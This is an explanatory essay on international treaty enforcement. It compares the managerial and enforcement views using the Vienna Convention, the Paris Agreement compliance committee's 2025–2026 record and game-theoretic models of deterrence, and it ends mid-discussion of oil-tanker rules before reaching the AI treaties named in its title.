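# Why sanctions are hard to design for international agreements: the Paris Agreement, the Security Council veto and proposed AI treaties

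## What a treaty can do to a state that breaks it

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments use treaties to lower tariffs, limit weapons, protect endangered species and slow climate change, and in recent years researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict the development of artificial intelligence. The drafters of any treaty have to settle what the other parties may do when one of them violates it. A government can fine or imprison people who break its laws, but no institution has that power over governments. The parties to a treaty therefore have to work out who will penalize a violator, how severe the penalty will be, and whether it can be imposed on a state more powerful than they are.

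Most treaties contain no penalty. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2012) found provisions for punishment in 77 of 234 agreements (33 percent) randomly sampled from those registered with the United Nations. The share was 46 percent for economic agreements and 44 percent for human rights agreements, but only 17 percent for security agreements and 9 percent for environmental ones. Only six of the 234 offered assistance to states that might have trouble complying.

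The 33 percent figure is generous, since it includes treaties whose only penalty is a right to complain to the United Nations Security Council, such as the Genocide Convention. But states may still punish violations of a treaty that has no punishment clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, though the temptation to cheat on it is large. Koremenos suspects that its drafters left them out on purpose, understanding that violators might be punished anyway.

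### Why treaty enforcement differs from domestic law

A state takes on treaty duties only by agreeing to them, whereas criminal law binds people without their individual consent. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty binds its parties (Article 26) but creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent (Article 34). A government that dislikes a proposed penalty can therefore decline to join, and negotiators know this while they draft the treaty.

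A state can usually leave a treaty it has joined. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the average agreement contains a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, parties to a treaty without such a clause are presumed unable to withdraw unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case they must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal releases a state from further performance but doesn't affect rights that already arose under the treaty. A state that can withdraw will therefore do so if the penalty for a violation would hurt it more than leaving.

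There is also no police force above states. In *Outcasting*, the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that international law is still enforced, but in a way that people used to modern states fail to recognize. Member states are relied on to shut violators out of the benefits of cooperation. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting and compare it with medieval Iceland, where private individuals enforced the law. On their account, when nobody enforces a treaty, it is usually because the states able to do so chose not to.

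### The possible responses

A sanction is a penalty that other states impose on a state because it broke a rule. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, for action by a group of states or an international organization. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers most of what a wronged state can do.

Publicity is the mildest response. The other parties, or a committee acting for them, announce that a state has fallen short and rely on embarrassment or outsiders' reactions. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, issues non-binding recommendations. Yet *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) credits its blacklists with considerable coercive power, because countries raised their standards to keep dealing with financial institutions abroad. Access to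 money probably motivated those countries more than shame did, so the case is weak evidence that publicity works on its own.

A treaty body can also withdraw membership privileges. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states' civilian nuclear programs and, in return, gives them equipment, training and advice. In June 1994 its board suspended technical assistance to North Korea.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention goes further and lets states stop performing the treaty itself. It requires a material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Between two parties the rule is simple: the wronged state may suspend the treaty or end it. Among many parties it depends on who acts:

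- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either toward the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

Suppose five states agree to cap their submarine fleets and one secretly doubles its own. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each of the other four could suspend the treaty for itself, since each accepted the cap only because the rest did. The article does not allow this for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so a state may not abuse prisoners because its enemy did. A state that invokes the article must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months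 to object.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law lets an injured state take against the state that wronged it. Unlike Article 60, it leaves the treaty in force and temporarily excuses the injured state from performing some duty. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, gives the example of a dispute in which France refused to let an American airline switch to an aircraft of a different size in London on its flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted this response, although it was harsher than the French measure, because it did not appear clearly disproportionate.

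Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice of what it intends and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps, such as freezing assets before the other side can move them. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. Its measures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at getting the violator to comply, since the International Law Commission treats them as inducement and not as punishment. If the injured state is wrong about the breach, it becomes a violator itself. Even if it is right, its response can still be unlawful. Hungary unjustifiably abandoned a joint project on the Danube, but when Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river, the International Court of Justice held the diversion unlawful because it was disproportionate. These conditions do not apply to retorsion, the legal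 term for unfriendly acts that break no duty, such as ending voluntary aid.

States can impose trade measures as countermeasures, but some treaty systems have trade measures of their own. The parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, have adopted a process for recommending that members suspend trade with a state that violates the convention. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, the parties withdraw the recommendation as soon as the state returns to compliance, for instance by passing the required legislation or submitting its missing annual reports.

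The heaviest response short of force is a Security Council order that binds every member of the United Nations, but any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Council must also find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and many treaty violations are none of these. In March 1992 the Council ordered all states to impose aviation, diplomatic and arms sanctions on Libya over its suspected role in the bombing of two airliners, one of them above Lockerbie in Scotland.

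### Reciprocity and its limits

Most of these responses rest on reciprocity, the practice of giving a partner what it gives you and withholding what it withholds. Reciprocity is well suited to trade. If one country raises a tariff in breach of an agreement, its partner can raise one in return, and exporters in the first country will complain to their own government. The World Trade Organization can likewise authorize a member that wins a case to suspend trade concessions toward the member that lost. Hathaway and Shapiro also find reciprocity in agreements on overflight rights for airlines, diplomatic protection and extradition. In each of these areas, a state supplies something its partner wants and can stop supplying it to that partner alone.

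A government that tortures its own citizens in breach of a treaty loses nothing if a neighbor begins torturing too, and the neighbor would have to commit a serious wrong to carry out a threat to do so. The International Law Commission observes that a rule limiting states to responses in kind would put "a premium on outrages", since decent states could not respond to the worst violations. Responding in kind has a related defect under climate treaties. A state that burns more coal because another missed its target slightly harms the violator, itself and everyone else, and can't confine the harm to the violator.

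A dangerous technology falls in between. If two rivals have agreed not to build a weapon, each has good reason to fear that the other will resume, and this fear may well keep both in compliance. But carrying out the threat to resume produces the arms race that the treaty was meant to prevent. If the danger is an accident that could hurt everyone, a second state running the same forbidden experiments roughly doubles the risk. Hoffman and colleagues note that all states have an interest in each state's adherence to a disarmament treaty, and they see this as the reason such treaties depend on independent inspection.

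Drafters can tie a treaty's rules to a separate benefit that can be withdrawn. A state that violates the European Convention on Human Rights risks expulsion from the Council of Europe, which would cut it off from the many programs and treaties open only to members. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives its parties trading rights that a persistent violator can lose. This approach works only where there is a benefit to take away. Hathaway and Shapiro point to Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated that other states had little left to withdraw.

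### The five steps of a sanction

A sanction changes a state's behavior only if five steps all succeed. Somebody has to detect the breach, attribute it to a particular state, decide to act, and impose a penalty that hurts the state, and the penalty then has to change what the state does. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 33 percent of the time.

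Violations are hard to detect because many treaties leave detection to the states themselves. Governments report each year on how well they could handle a disease outbreak, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that critics routinely question these reports because a government can easily manipulate its own assessment. Outside evaluations were supposed to fix this, but they are voluntary. Even when the damage is obvious, inspectors may be unable to identify who caused it. They have long struggled, for example, to connect oil slicks at sea to the ships that left them.

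Deciding to act can take longer than all the other steps combined. The Security Council called on South Africa to end apartheid, its system of racial segregation, in 1960. In 1963 it asked states to stop selling the country arms, but Britain and France were among the states that objected to anything punitive, and the Council made the embargo mandatory only in 1977. Nobody disputed during those seventeen years what South Africa was doing or who was responsible.

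Whether a sanction hurts the target depends mostly on who takes part. The Caribbean state of Antigua won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. As of 2011 Antigua had not done so. The United States supplied 58 percent of its imports, so a trade fight would have hurt Antigua far more. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that sanctions on Libya by only the few countries directly harmed would have put little pressure on it, whereas the Security Council's order brought in every country.

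Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial, which makes it one of the better examples of a sanction passing all five steps. But in August 1998, more than six years after the first sanctions, the Council was still demanding that Libya hand over the suspects. Burma's rulers carried on under extensive sanctions from many countries. Even severe sanctions change a government's conduct only if it minds them more than it minds giving way. A state that expects all five steps to work may never commit the breach. Such successes are hard to observe, so the cases on record are mostly those in which the threat had already failed, and they make sanctions look less effective than they are.

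### Participation, depth and compliance

Judging a treaty requires looking at participation (how many states join), depth (how much it requires beyond what they would have done anyway) and compliance (how far they do what it requires). High compliance alone is weak evidence of success, because nearly every state will comply with a treaty that requires nothing new. Suppose 190 countries of equal size each promise to cut a pollutant by 1 percent more than they had planned, and all keep the promise. If only 40 of them instead joined a stricter treaty, promised 10 percent and delivered 8, participation and compliance would be lower, but the total cut in pollution would be about 70 percent larger.

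Depth, participation and compliance are hard to increase together. Deeper commitments are harder to keep, so fewer states join, or more of those that join cheat. A penalty may improve compliance, but it gives a nervous government a reason to stay out or to insist on weaker terms. Hoffman and colleagues describe a pattern of this sort, in which states regularly adopt binding treaties but strip them of ambitious content, which they save for non-binding declarations. Penalties could also encourage states to join. A state that fears being the only one to keep its word may refuse to join unless cheats will be punished, and Koremenos argues that punishment provisions make possible some agreements that states would otherwise never sign. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject.

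Much of the disagreement about enforcement is among four views. The managerial view is that states break treaties mostly because they lack capacity or the rules are unclear, so help and review work better than penalties. Its best-known application is the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose compliance committee has no power to punish. The enforcement view is that agreements that ask much of states hold only if states lose more by cheating than they gain. Other critics argue that sanctions fail against great powers, however well they may work against other states. Some treaty designers answer that the main weakness is that a violator can block the decision to impose sanctions, which drafters can prevent by writing sanctions that take effect without a new vote.

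## The case for help instead of penalties: the Paris Agreement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, set out the standard version of the managerial view in an article, *On Compliance* (1993), and a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, so a violation is usually something to diagnose and fix, and drafters who concentrate on penalties are addressing the wrong problem. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is probably the largest treaty to work this way. Its compliance committee can help, question and report on the 194 parties, but cannot punish them.

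### Why governments might comply without penalties

Chayes and Chayes first pointed out that a government that dislikes a proposed rule can bargain to change it or stay out of the treaty, so the final rules are mostly ones the parties can accept. Once the treaty is in force, ministries write it into their procedures and obeying it becomes routine. Few governments have the staff to constantly reconsider whether each of their treaties is still worth keeping. Officials also regard a treaty as a promise, and other governments expect an explanation when a party departs from it.

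If that is right, most violations have causes other than a decision to cheat, and Chayes and Chayes suggested three. Treaty language is often vague, so two governments can read the same clause differently in good faith. Some states lack the money, data or trained staff to do what they promised. And a treaty may require economic changes that take years, so a state can be moving toward compliance and still be in breach at the deadline.

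The most direct argument against penalties is that some governments are unable to comply. Suppose a government complies whenever complying costs it less than the penalty would. Other countries can then try to get it to comply by raising the penalty or by helping to lower the cost of complying. But a ministry with no emissions data and nobody to collect it can't afford to produce an emissions inventory, however large the penalty is, and a trade ban would shrink the budget from which the government might have hired statisticians. Training and equipment would lower the cost of complying to something the government could afford.

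Chayes and Chayes also thought that penalties were a poor tool against states that could comply. States that impose sanctions lose trade, spend diplomatic effort and have to hold a coalition together. Sanctions fall mostly on weak states, which makes the sanctions look illegitimate. Chayes and Chayes concluded that treaties seldom provide for sanctions, that states seldom use them where treaties do, and that they are unlikely to work when used.

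Their alternative still put pressure on states. States would report on their own conduct, experts would check the reports, and a treaty body would settle what unclear rules mean. A state that fell short would have to explain itself repeatedly to governments whose cooperation it needs on other matters. The "new sovereignty" of their title refers to the idea that a modern state can do little alone, so it needs to keep its standing in the organizations through which states deal with each other.

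Cold War arms control shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In 1983 the United States detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses did not allow one. American officials kept raising the issue. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty. The treaty set no penalty for the violation. But the United States had also refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, so the Soviet government risked losing that treaty as well as facing criticism.

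Chayes and Chayes accepted that some states cheat deliberately. They also thought that a treaty can survive some violation, and that how much depends on its subject. A few late reports do little harm to an environmental treaty, but a security treaty may collapse after one serious breach. The managerial view is therefore strongest where breaches are common, minor and unintended. Yet governments rarely write offers of assistance into treaties. In Koremenos's sample, such offers were far rarer than punishment clauses.

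### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Under Article 4 of the agreement, every party must prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it writes every five years and in which it chooses its own target. The agreement says that each plan "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". "Will" is weaker than "shall", the word treaty drafters use for firm duties. Parties must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving their plans, but they have no clear duty to succeed.

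| Subject | What a party owes | Can the committee open a case without the party's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an NDC every five years and keeping one in force | Binding | Yes |
| Size of the target | The party decides, and should go beyond its last plan | No |
| Reaching the target | The party must pursue measures aimed at it | No |
| Emissions inventory and progress report every two years | Binding, but the poorest countries and small island states may choose when | Yes |
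| Taking part in the review of progress | Binding | Yes |
| Reports on climate finance | Binding for developed countries | Yes |

The result can look perverse. If a country promises to halve its emissions but cuts them by only 5 percent, the committee has no ground for a case as long as the country filed its plan on time and reports the shortfall accurately. Yet the committee will write to a country that halves its emissions but never files its plan.

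The case for this arrangement is that governments would have set smaller targets, or stayed out, if a committee could hold them to the numbers, and that a public plan at least gives voters, investors and other governments a standard to judge them by. The arrangement also limits what can be concluded from the committee's record, because a state can easily file a document without changing anything else.

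### How the committee handles a case

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement creates the committee and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The parties set out its detailed procedure in decision 20/CMA.1, adopted at Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The committee has twelve members: two from each of the five UN regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. They decide by consensus if they can and, as a last resort, by a three-quarters majority of the members present and voting.

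A party can refer itself to the committee but cannot refer another party. The committee must also open a case on its own initiative if a party has failed to submit or maintain an NDC, send in a mandatory report, take part in the review of progress, or send in a required communication about future climate finance. The members have no discretion over whether to open these cases, because the only test is whether the party submitted the document or took part. They are not allowed to judge the quality of a plan or report.

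A separate rule covers what the reports contain. If expert reviewers find "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a party's reports and the reporting rules, the committee may take the matter up only with that party's consent. As of July 2026, the committee's members had yet to agree on what makes an inconsistency significant or persistent, according to the UN climate secretariat's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). The committee may also look into systemic problems that many parties share, but it may not use that power to examine an individual party.

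After opening a case, the committee notifies the party and asks for an explanation. The party can send information, ask for a consultation and attend the discussion, though not the part in which members draft and adopt their decision. The members must take account of the party's capabilities and circumstances. They can then choose among five measures:

- hold a dialogue with the party about its difficulties and how to get finance, technology or training;
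- help it approach the international bodies that provide them;
- make recommendations to the party, and pass them to those bodies if it consents;
- recommend that it draw up an action plan, and help with the plan if asked;
- issue a finding of fact.

The harshest measure the Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take is a finding of fact, and only in cases about missing documents or missed reviews. The committee would state officially that a party had not submitted its plan, for example, and nothing further would follow. Under Decision 20/CMA.1, the committee may not act as an enforcement or dispute settlement mechanism, nor "impose penalties or sanctions". It can't suspend a party's vote or cut off its access to climate funds.

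### The record since 2025

The committee's first large test came with the NDCs due on 10 February 2025. When it met that April, 171 of the 195 parties had not submitted one, and it opened a case on each of them. It opened another 37 cases over missing reports, as UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records. Submissions arrived unevenly over the next fifteen months. The counts below come from that report, the July 2026 report and UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026).

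| End of committee meeting | NDCs submitted since the previous meeting | Parties still without a new NDC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | | 171 of 195 |
| 18 July 2025 | 8 | 163 of 195 |
| 2 October 2025 | 33 | 130 of 195 |
| 27 March 2026 | 75 | 55 of 194 |
| 10 July 2026 | 10 | 45 of 194 |

By 10 July 2026, 149 parties had submitted the plan due seventeen months earlier. The other 45 had failed to renew their plans, but their older ones were still in force. The total had risen to 163 by 9 November, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), an early draft of the closing decision for COP31, the UN climate summit held in Antalya that month. A later UNFCCC draft put the total at 167 on 18 November, which left 27 parties still to submit.

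Reporting went better. Of the 119 parties with a firm deadline of 31 December 2024 for their first reports, 105 had submitted everything by July 2026, and the number in default had fallen from 37 to 14. The review of progress is well behind. Every party must take part, but only 49 had done so by July 2026, and the UNFCCC report projected that 108 would still be waiting after the November session. Much of that delay arises because the secretariat schedules countries in groups. The June 2026 session included 37.

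Despite several reminders, more than 45 parties had not replied to the committee by October 2025, and 28 still had not by March 2026. That month the committee decided to write to each of the 28, asking for information or a consultation and reminding them that it "shall take appropriate measures". Its members also discussed naming them in the committee's next report, but disagreed and postponed the decision.

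By July 2026 the number of silent parties had fallen to 12. The committee's members disagreed about whether to name them a second time. They decided to invite the 12 to a consultation at the September 2026 meeting, nineteen months after the deadline, and to discuss there whether their responses warranted naming them in the committee's annual report. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) also lists two other questions for that meeting: which of the permitted measures to use, and whether to alert the full conference of parties to systemic problems.

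Naming parties is contentious because publicity is itself a mild sanction, and a member who takes "non-punitive" literally has grounds to object to publishing a list meant to embarrass. Yet the list would reveal little. The NDC registry is public, so anyone can already work out which parties have not submitted a plan, and naming them would add only that they had also ignored the committee's letters. Nine of the twelve members could in principle outvote the objectors. The committee has so far preferred to keep talking, which is consistent with its mandate but also means that a few members can delay its mildest form of pressure for months.

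### Did the letters cause the submissions?

The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, thinks the process has worked. Its paper *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026) credits the committee with aiding 106 submissions after it contacted 171 parties, and says 45 parties still haven't submitted. But 106 submissions would leave 65 parties, not 45. The 106 is most likely a slip for 126, since the committee's own counts add up to 126 (8 + 33 + 75 + 10), which would leave 45.

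Twenty-four parties had submitted plans by April 2025, and adding 126 gives 150. The total of 149 almost certainly leaves out the United States, which had submitted a plan before its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. C2ES also writes that 208 parties failed to meet their obligations, but the agreement has fewer parties than that. The committee opened 208 cases, as UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) shows, and many parties were the subject of two.

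Correcting the arithmetic makes the committee's record look better, but it doesn't show that the letters had any effect. The secretariat's principal legal adviser, Christine Adam, told the March 2026 meeting that the committee's efforts had driven the resolution of 50 cases in 2025. All 50 closed after the committee wrote, but it wrote to every late party, so there is no group of late parties without a letter to compare them with.

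The timing suggests that summits mattered more than the committee's reminders. Eight parties submitted plans in the three and a half months after the April 2025 meeting. The pace rose to about thirteen a month between mid-July and early October, a period that included a special climate summit at the United Nations in New York on 24 September. The committee had asked for replies by 22 September, so the effects of the summit and the deadline can't be separated. The pace stayed at about thirteen a month through the period that included COP30, the November 2025 summit in Brazil, then dropped to about three a month in the spring of 2026, although the committee was still sending reminders. Four more plans arrived in nine days during COP31.

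One political decision accounts for 28 of the 75 submissions in the committee's best period. The European Union and its 27 member states count as 28 parties but submit one joint plan. They submitted it in November 2025, just before COP30, after member governments had argued for months over the target. A letter from the committee in Bonn is very unlikely to have settled that argument.

In the previous round, around 150 parties had submitted new or updated plans by the Glasgow summit in November 2021, a year before the parties adopted the committee's full rules of procedure. The comparison is rough because the two rounds differed in many ways, including a pandemic, but a similar number of parties submitted plans without a mass mailing.

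There is better evidence that the letters produced replies. After the individual letters of spring 2026, the number of silent parties fell from 28 to 12 in less than four months, with no summit in that period. Sixteen parties wrote to explain the state of their NDCs. In the same months the members were openly discussing whether to name those who stayed silent, so a small threat may have helped. Only ten new plans arrived, though, and some would have arrived anyway. The letters probably made a modest difference for governments that had lost track of the deadline or needed an argument to use with their own finance ministry, and almost none for the large emitters.

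In the next round, for which plans are due on 11 February 2030, the committee could test whether its letters work by writing first to half of the late parties, chosen at random, and to the rest two months later. The delay would do little harm, and comparing the two groups would give better evidence of the letters' effect than another fifteen months of totals.

### Incapacity or unwillingness

The managerial view depends on why states break rules, and the committee has collected some direct evidence on this. In their replies, parties reported a lack of money and late payments from the institutions that were supposed to support them. They also described gaps in emissions data, no working system for compiling an inventory, staff turnover, reorganized ministries, slow procurement and long internal approvals. Some cited political instability or armed conflict. Chayes and Chayes would have predicted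 almost all the problems listed in the 2025 UNFCCC report.

The list is limited as evidence because it relies on governments' own explanations. A government that missed the deadline because it did not care, or because its coal industry objected, would be unlikely to say so and could easily cite procurement instead. Staff shortages are also partly a choice. If a finance ministry gives climate reporting the lowest priority, the climate office will have a real lack of capacity.

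The pattern of defaults also gives mixed support to the idea that capacity is the main obstacle. By July 2026, 88 percent of the 119 parties with a firm reporting deadline had reported, compared with 28 (37 percent) of the 75 least developed countries and small island states. Limited capacity could explain the gap, but these countries may also report when they choose, so they had less reason to hurry. The European Union has as much administrative capacity as any party, yet it was nine months late with its NDC because its members disagreed, which is neither incapacity in the usual sense nor a decision to cheat.

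Unclear rules also played some part. The agreement requires "successive" NDCs, and in April 2025 the committee's members held three views of what the word means. Some thought a new plan must run to a later date than the old one, some thought it could improve on the old one in other ways, and some thought the term referred to the five-year cycle. The members also disagree about which countries count as developed and therefore owe reports on future climate finance. Some would let a country classify itself, and others would use a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. The managerial remedy fits these problems well, because it would be unreasonable to punish a state for breaking a rule that the committee itself can't agree on how to interpret.

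Help has barely been tried. The committee has no money to give and couldn't afford to hold its consultations in person. It consulted four parties by video in the autumn of 2025, and representatives of finance and training bodies joined if the party wanted them. One of the four had submitted its plan by March 2026, and the committee was still following up with the other three in July. Another party asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend. The guide telling parties where to find support was not ready until July 2026. The supply of help may also be shrinking. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to an analysis that found climate-finance pledges had fallen 70 percent as countries met in Antalya.

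A critic who says that help failed to bring in the last 45 parties overlooks that most of them never received it. This is a fair defense of the managerial view in principle, but it also shows a practical problem with that view. Drafters can easily write penalties into a treaty, whereas help requires continuing funding from states that have their own reasons to economize and face no penalty for failing to pay.

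### Pledges, contributions and the temperature goal

The larger hope for the Paris Agreement, apart from the paperwork discussed so far, is that public plans and regular review will push governments to cut emissions more than they otherwise would. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this mechanism in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016).

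The participants played in groups for real money and could contribute to a common goal. They proposed a target for the group, announced individual pledges, and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups had a review process, in which players could assess what the others were doing. Players in these groups proposed higher targets and pledged more, but the review process hardly changed how much they contributed.

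A simple example shows the incentive behind such results. Suppose five players can pay into a fund, and every euro paid in returns 40 cents to each of them. The group receives two euros for each one paid, but the payer gets back only 40 cents and so loses 60. A high pledge costs nothing and earns approval, and review increases that approval. But players still do better by not following through, unless the disapproval they would face for each euro withheld bothers them more than losing 60 cents.

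Laboratory players are poor stand-ins for governments. They have no voters, courts or newspapers to remind them of a pledge, and they don't have to deal with the same partners for decades on trade and defense. The experiment also leaves out the most common cause of breach under the managerial view, because every player could afford to contribute and understood the rules. It therefore didn't test whether help works. It tested whether review alone moves players who are able to contribute but would rather not, and review had almost no effect on them. Such reluctance is probably a bigger obstacle to cutting emissions in a large economy than to filing a report.

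Even if governments carried out every current pledge, they would fall well short of the agreement's goal, which is to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The world would still warm by about 2.6°C, according to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* by Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief (Stiell, 2026). He compares this with well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation.

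The Paris Agreement seems likely to account for some of the improvement and very unlikely to account for all of it, but its share is uncertain. The draft COP31 decision attributes the 4°C figure only to "some projections" made before the agreement. Stiell notes that more than 90 percent of new renewable power projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. Governments would be building many of them for that reason even without a treaty. But climate policy helped create the market in which those technologies became cheap.

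Ambition is also hard to sustain through persuasion. In Antalya, the parties failed to adopt the closing decision whose drafts contained these figures. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The drafts also urged late parties to submit their plans as soon as possible, so that request was not adopted either.

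Defenders of the managerial view can reply that penalties would have produced a treaty with fewer members or weaker commitments. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty before Paris, had penalties and did not keep all its members, though the United States has also left the penalty-free Paris Agreement twice. Defenders of the enforcement view answer that near-universal compliance is not much of an achievement when the rules require so little.

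### Liability outside the committee

The bar on penalties binds the committee, but for some years it was unclear whether it also protected the parties from ordinary legal liability. Several large emitters argued that the climate treaties were a complete system, so a state that met its duties under them could not be liable for climate damage under general international law. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in July 2025 in an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which the UN General Assembly had requested at the urging of the Pacific state of Vanuatu.

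The Court gave the vaguer parts of the Paris Agreement more force than many governments had expected. It held that a party has only limited discretion over its target. Each party must exercise stringent due diligence so that its plan reflects its highest possible ambition and the plans together can achieve the 1.5°C goal. The duty to pursue domestic measures also requires real effort, and a state that makes none is in breach even if it files every document on time. The compliance committee may not examine whether a party has met either of these duties.

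The Court also found that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty also binds states outside the climate treaties, so a state cannot escape it by leaving the Paris Agreement. A state that fails to act against its emissions, for example by continuing to license or subsidize fossil fuel production, may commit a wrongful act. It would then have to stop, and it might owe compensation to states that suffered damage.

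An injured state would face several obstacles to collecting compensation. It would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between its loss and a particular state's wrongful conduct, even though many countries have been emitting for more than a century. The International Court of Justice thought this difficult but possible in its advisory opinion, which is not binding. The injured state would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority.

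The opinion may matter more in national courts than between states, since those courts can cite it when they order their own governments to act. Between states, it strengthens the legal basis for countermeasures against a government that makes no serious effort. But the countries with the clearest injuries are mostly small and poor, and would be in much the same position as Antigua when it won the right to retaliate against the United States.

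## The case for penalties: trade bans, tariffs and the record of treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, defended the enforcement view against Chayes and Chayes and other managerial writers. They accepted that states keep most of their treaties and that penalties have had little to do with it. But they argued that governments choose what to promise, and rarely spend years negotiating a rule they expect everyone to break. Governments that can't punish cheating will mostly sign treaties that nobody is much tempted to cheat on.

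Downs and colleagues compare the managerial argument to the reasoning of a school board member who judges orchestras by counting wrong notes. The orchestras in her district hold 75 percent fewer rehearsals than those in a neighboring district but make as few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Many well-known treaties had little depth, meaning that they required governments to change little from what they would have done without a treaty. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, required cuts in launchers and bombers. But it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what the two governments had already planned.

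### Why deeper treaties need larger penalties

Suppose two states sign a treaty that benefits both, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complies. A state that complies alone ends up worse off than it would be with no treaty. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The wronged state's only available penalty is to suspend the treaty for some years, during which neither state gains from it. Suppose also that each government values a gain next year at 80 percent of the same gain now. The table shows four versions of the treaty, with gains in billions of dollars relative to having no treaty.

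| Depth of the treaty | Yearly gain to each state if both comply | Cheater's gain in the year it cheats | Extra gain from cheating | Years of suspension needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Deep | 12 | 48 | 36 | 7 |
| Very deep | 14 | 74 | 60 | No length is enough |

Under the moderate treaty, a cheater immediately gains an extra $10 billion. A one-year suspension would cost it $8 billion the following year, which it values at $6.4 billion today, so it would cheat. A second year of suspension would raise the loss to $11.5 billion in today's terms, so it would not cheat. Under the very deep treaty, even permanent suspension would cost the cheater $56 billion in today's terms, less than the $60 billion it gains. Both states would prefer this treaty to the other three, but they could sustain it only with a penalty from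 outside the treaty, such as a tariff.

Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern requires only that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

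In this model, a penalty works if the cheater loses at least as much from it as it gained by cheating, regardless of the harm to others. This can conflict with the law on countermeasures, which requires them to be proportionate to the injury. If a breach earns one state $10 billion and costs each of fifty others $100 million, all fifty could impose losses equal to their own and the cheater would still gain $5 billion.

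Governments may also keep penalties low on purpose. Downs and colleagues point out that a leader who favors free trade today may next year face an industry willing to pay a lot for protection. Leaders who expect this will want penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they badly need to, and technical assistance would not remove that motive.

### Deliberate violations

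According to the managerial view, most violations come from incapacity, unclear rules or economic upheaval. Violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five naval powers, are hard to explain this way. Downs and colleagues describe the treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which lack of training does not explain. Two American aircraft carriers also weighed almost 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack, so that dispute was at least partly about what the rules meant.

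Oil tankers allow a better comparison, because the problem stayed the same while the rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978, governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water to keep it from mixing with oil. Port officials could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

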